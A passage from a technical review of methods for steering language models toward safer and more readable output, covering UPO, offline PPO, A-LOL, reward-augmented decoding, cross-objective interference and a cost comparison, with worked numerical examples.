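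In one printed example, a user asks for more ways to abuse a pet gerbil. KTO suggested keeping it in conditions that are bad for its health, while UPO suggested letting it rule the household. UPO's answer is encouraging, but the researchers picked the examples to show where UPO does better.

### How much does the reward contribute?

UPO adds imitation and weights it by the reward. Badrinath and colleagues came close to separating these two effects when they replaced the composite reward with a random number between 0 and 1, which leaves a noisy form of SFT on both chosen and rejected responses. With the random reward, LLaMA-13B's win rate was 47.4%, compared with 44.4% with the real reward and 41.8% with KTO. So the gain in overall quality may come entirely from imitation. They didn't measure this model's toxicity or reading level, so we don't know how much of UPO's advantage on those two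 measures depends on the reward.

The default weights could hardly have changed the reading level much. Suppose half of the clean training responses are at grade 4, with a weight of 1.28, and half are at grade 9, with a weight of 1.00. A model that imitated the weighted data perfectly would write at grade 4 about 56% of the time instead of 50%. When the researchers made readability the only auxiliary reward, the weight on a grade-4 response became about 148 times that on a grade-9 response. Yet the readability reward rose surprisingly little, from 0.51 with the default weights to roughly 0.52 to 0.56, depending on which of their KTO figures one starts from.

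The gain may be small because the experiments used a weaker exponent. The published code multiplies $R - V$ by a "temperature", which is 0.5 in the list of settings. If the factor was 0.5 and not 5, the three weights in the first table would be 1.03, 1.00 and 0.67. UPO would then have trained the model to imitate abusive responses two thirds as strongly as ordinary ones. The preference objective's tendency towards harder text, or the single pass through the data, could also explain the small gain.

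Doubling $\alpha$ made almost no difference either. The violation rate went from 23.8% to 23.3% and the readability reward from 0.51 to 0.50. Badrinath and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but one would also expect it if the reward had little effect on the outputs.

The best evidence that the reward matters comes from LLaMA-13B models trained with different preference weights. The correlation between the weight on readability and the readability achieved was 0.75, and the equivalent correlation for safety was 0.48. A developer can therefore use the weights to influence readability and safety, though not very precisely. The classifier that scored safety also supplied the training reward, which could exaggerate UPO's success.

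### Reinforcement learning on recorded responses

Offline PPO applies PPO's training rule to recorded responses, so it doesn't need to generate new ones. To add the auxiliary rewards, Badrinath and colleagues gave each response a binary reward for being chosen or rejected and added the composite reward to that binary reward. On LLaMA-13B, the results were close to UPO's, with differences in both measures within the margins of error. Over all five models, however, the auxiliary rewards had almost no effect. The violation rate was 37.1% with them and 36.6% without them.

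Adding the composite reward to the binary reward may be the problem. If the binary rewards were 1 and 0, an abusive response that annotators chose would total 1.145, and a perfect response that they rejected would total 1.00. The composite reward never exceeds 1, so it could never outweigh the annotators' choice within a pair. A larger multiplier on the composite reward might help, though the researchers saw occasional exploding losses with this method, often when safety had more weight than readability.

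A-LOL, another offline method, did much worse than SFT on safety. It weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model. This ratio compounds over a long text. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probability than the reference model does, the ratio is about 21,000. A-LOL limits the ratio by clipping it, but training still sometimes broke down, and on Pythia-6.9B its responses were typically more than ten times as long as the chosen ones. Badrinath and colleagues did some tuning for A-LOL, so a lack of tuning doesn't obviously explain the poor results.

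### Choose safer words during generation

Deng and Raffel's reward-augmented decoding (RAD) steers a language model with a small reward model. It multiplies the probability of each of the roughly 20 most likely next tokens by $e^{\beta\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the predicted reward and $\beta$ is the steering strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the model would continue with an insult 60% of the time and a neutral word 40% of the time, and the predicted rewards are 0.90 for the insult and 0.95 for the neutral word. At $\beta = 50$, the neutral word's chance rises to 89%.

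The reward model has to score unfinished sentences, so Deng and Raffel trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to predict a comment's final toxicity rating after every token. They used two million comments rated by people and gave more weight to later tokens, when more of the comment was visible. They then ran the RealToxicityPrompts test with 25 continuations per prompt.

| Language model | Steering strength $\beta$ | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
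|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | None | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 50 | 1.4% | 13.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | None | 21.5% | 10.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 100 | 8.1% | 12.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 200 | 5.5% | 14.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 500 | 1.9% | 28.6 |

On GPT-2 large, moderate steering with RAD removed nearly all toxic continuations with little loss of fluency. This is about as good as Quark, although the two can't be compared exactly because Quark's score comes from an older version of the Perspective API. RAD's reward model was trained on human ratings rather than on scores from the API that judged the output, so the result is less likely to reflect the API's quirks.

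LLaMA was harder to steer, and getting its toxic rate below 2% nearly tripled perplexity. LLaMA and the reward model split text into tokens differently, which Deng and Raffel suspect distorted the reward model's scores. They recommend using a reward model from the same family as the language model. The effect of steering on LLaMA may also be slightly smaller than the table suggests, because the unsteered text was sampled using a different rule.

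RAD needs extra computation to score 20 candidates at every step. Deng and Raffel estimate that it multiplies the computation for generation by 3.4 with GPT-2 large but adds only 3% with LLaMA-65B, because the reward model stays the same size. Their figures imply an increase of about 14% for LLaMA-13B.

Troshin and colleagues removed most of this cost. Their reward model reads the text once and predicts a reward for every possible next token:

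$$\hat r(v \mid x) = \langle h(x), w\rangle + \langle h(x), W e(v)\rangle$$

Here the vectors $h(x)$ and $e(v)$ represent the text so far and the candidate token $v$, and the parameters $w$ and $W$ are learned. The first term scores the existing text, and the second estimates how the new token would change that score. This model, when trained to copy the original RAD model's scores, achieved almost the same combination of toxicity and fluency with one call per token instead of 20. Training it on human ratings alone made the text slightly less fluent.

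The shortcut limits how much a token's reward can depend on what came before. In an example from Troshin and colleagues, a rule allows some full names and blocks others, so whether a surname is acceptable depends on the first name. With enough names, no model of this form can represent the rule exactly. Modeling the toxicity data didn't require that flexibility, but modeling subtler kinds of harm might.

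Neither team tested reading level, and a reward model trained to lower the grade might give high scores to the same broken text that grade formulas rate as easy to read. The experiments also used models that continue text rather than preference-trained assistants, so they did not test RAD in the setting where ConDPO failed.

### When one reward crowds out another

Training directly on several rewards can also lower one of them, which Lu and Jiang call cross-objective interference. They compared nine reinforcement learning algorithms for training on several rewards, five that combine the rewards and four that combine the gradients. The models solved maths problems and earned rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

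The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine algorithms improved conciseness and clarity but lowered accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the simplest algorithm, a fixed weighted sum, produced this tradeoff. At 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy again fell on every model tested except Qwen3-8B-Base.

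For a small training step of size $\eta$, Lu and Jiang prove that the average of reward $r_m$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\;\text{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

where $s$ is the combined score and the covariance is taken over the model's own responses to a prompt, then averaged over prompts. An objective improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to do well on it. For the readability part of ConDPO's composite reward, the covariance is

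$$0.05\,\text{Var}(r_{\text{read}}) + 0.95\,\text{Cov}(r_{\text{read}}, r_{\text{safe}})$$

If readability has a standard deviation of 0.4 and safety one of 0.1, a correlation below about −0.21 between them makes the whole expression negative. Training on the composite reward then makes text harder to read, even though readability is part of that reward. Questions like the one about painkillers could produce such a correlation. UPO's imitation term has the same weakness because it also multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the combined score.

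Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, monitors this covariance during training and raises an objective's weight only when its covariance falls below a set level. With a fixed weighted sum, accuracy on the maths test fell by 0.149 from its peak and ended at 0.358. With COVER, it fell by 0.101 and ended at 0.435. On a programming test, COVER reduced the drop from 0.141 to 0.090. COVER reduces interference but does not eliminate it, and these experiments did not include toxicity or reading level.

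Conflict-averse gradient methods instead look for an update that improves every objective at once. Suppose a model has two parameters, safety improves fastest in the direction (4, 0), and readability in the direction (−2, 1). Adding the two gives (2, 1), a step that makes readability worse. MGDA, the classic example of these methods, takes the shortest weighted average of the two directions, about (0.11, 0.65), which improves both objectives by the same amount. This step is much smaller than the sum, and MGDA usually has to compute a separate gradient for each objective. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) adapts the idea to preference pairs.

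In Lu and Jiang's comparison, MGDA and the other three gradient-based algorithms also lost accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. Interference appeared even when the gradients did not strongly conflict, so avoiding gradient conflicts is not enough to prevent it.

### What each method costs, and who can adjust it

Conditioning's main attraction is that a user can change the trade-off without retraining the model. Of the alternatives, only RAD also offers this.

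| Method | Extra cost in training | Extra cost in use | Changing the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPO | At most 0.4% more time than KTO | None | Train another model |
| Offline PPO with auxiliary rewards | An extra pass through the language model | None | Train another model |
| RAD | One small reward model, reusable for other language models | 3% for LLaMA-65B, 240% for GPT-2 large | Change $\beta$ |
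| Conditioning on a target reward | Scoring the training data | A few tokens in the prompt | Change the target |

Training LLaMA-13B once with UPO took only about a day on eight A100 graphics processors, including evaluation. But a publisher who wanted one edition for ten-year-olds and another for teenagers would need to train two models, and probably more, because the weights influence the reading level only loosely. Models conditioned on preference weights don't need retraining for each edition, but the publisher would still have to find suitable weights by trial and error.

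Developers also have to recalibrate RAD's $\beta$ for every language model. At $\beta = 100$, GPT-2 large produced a toxic continuation for 0.5% of prompts, and LLaMA-65B did for 8.1%. A target reward would make recalibration unnecessary if the model had learned to follow it.
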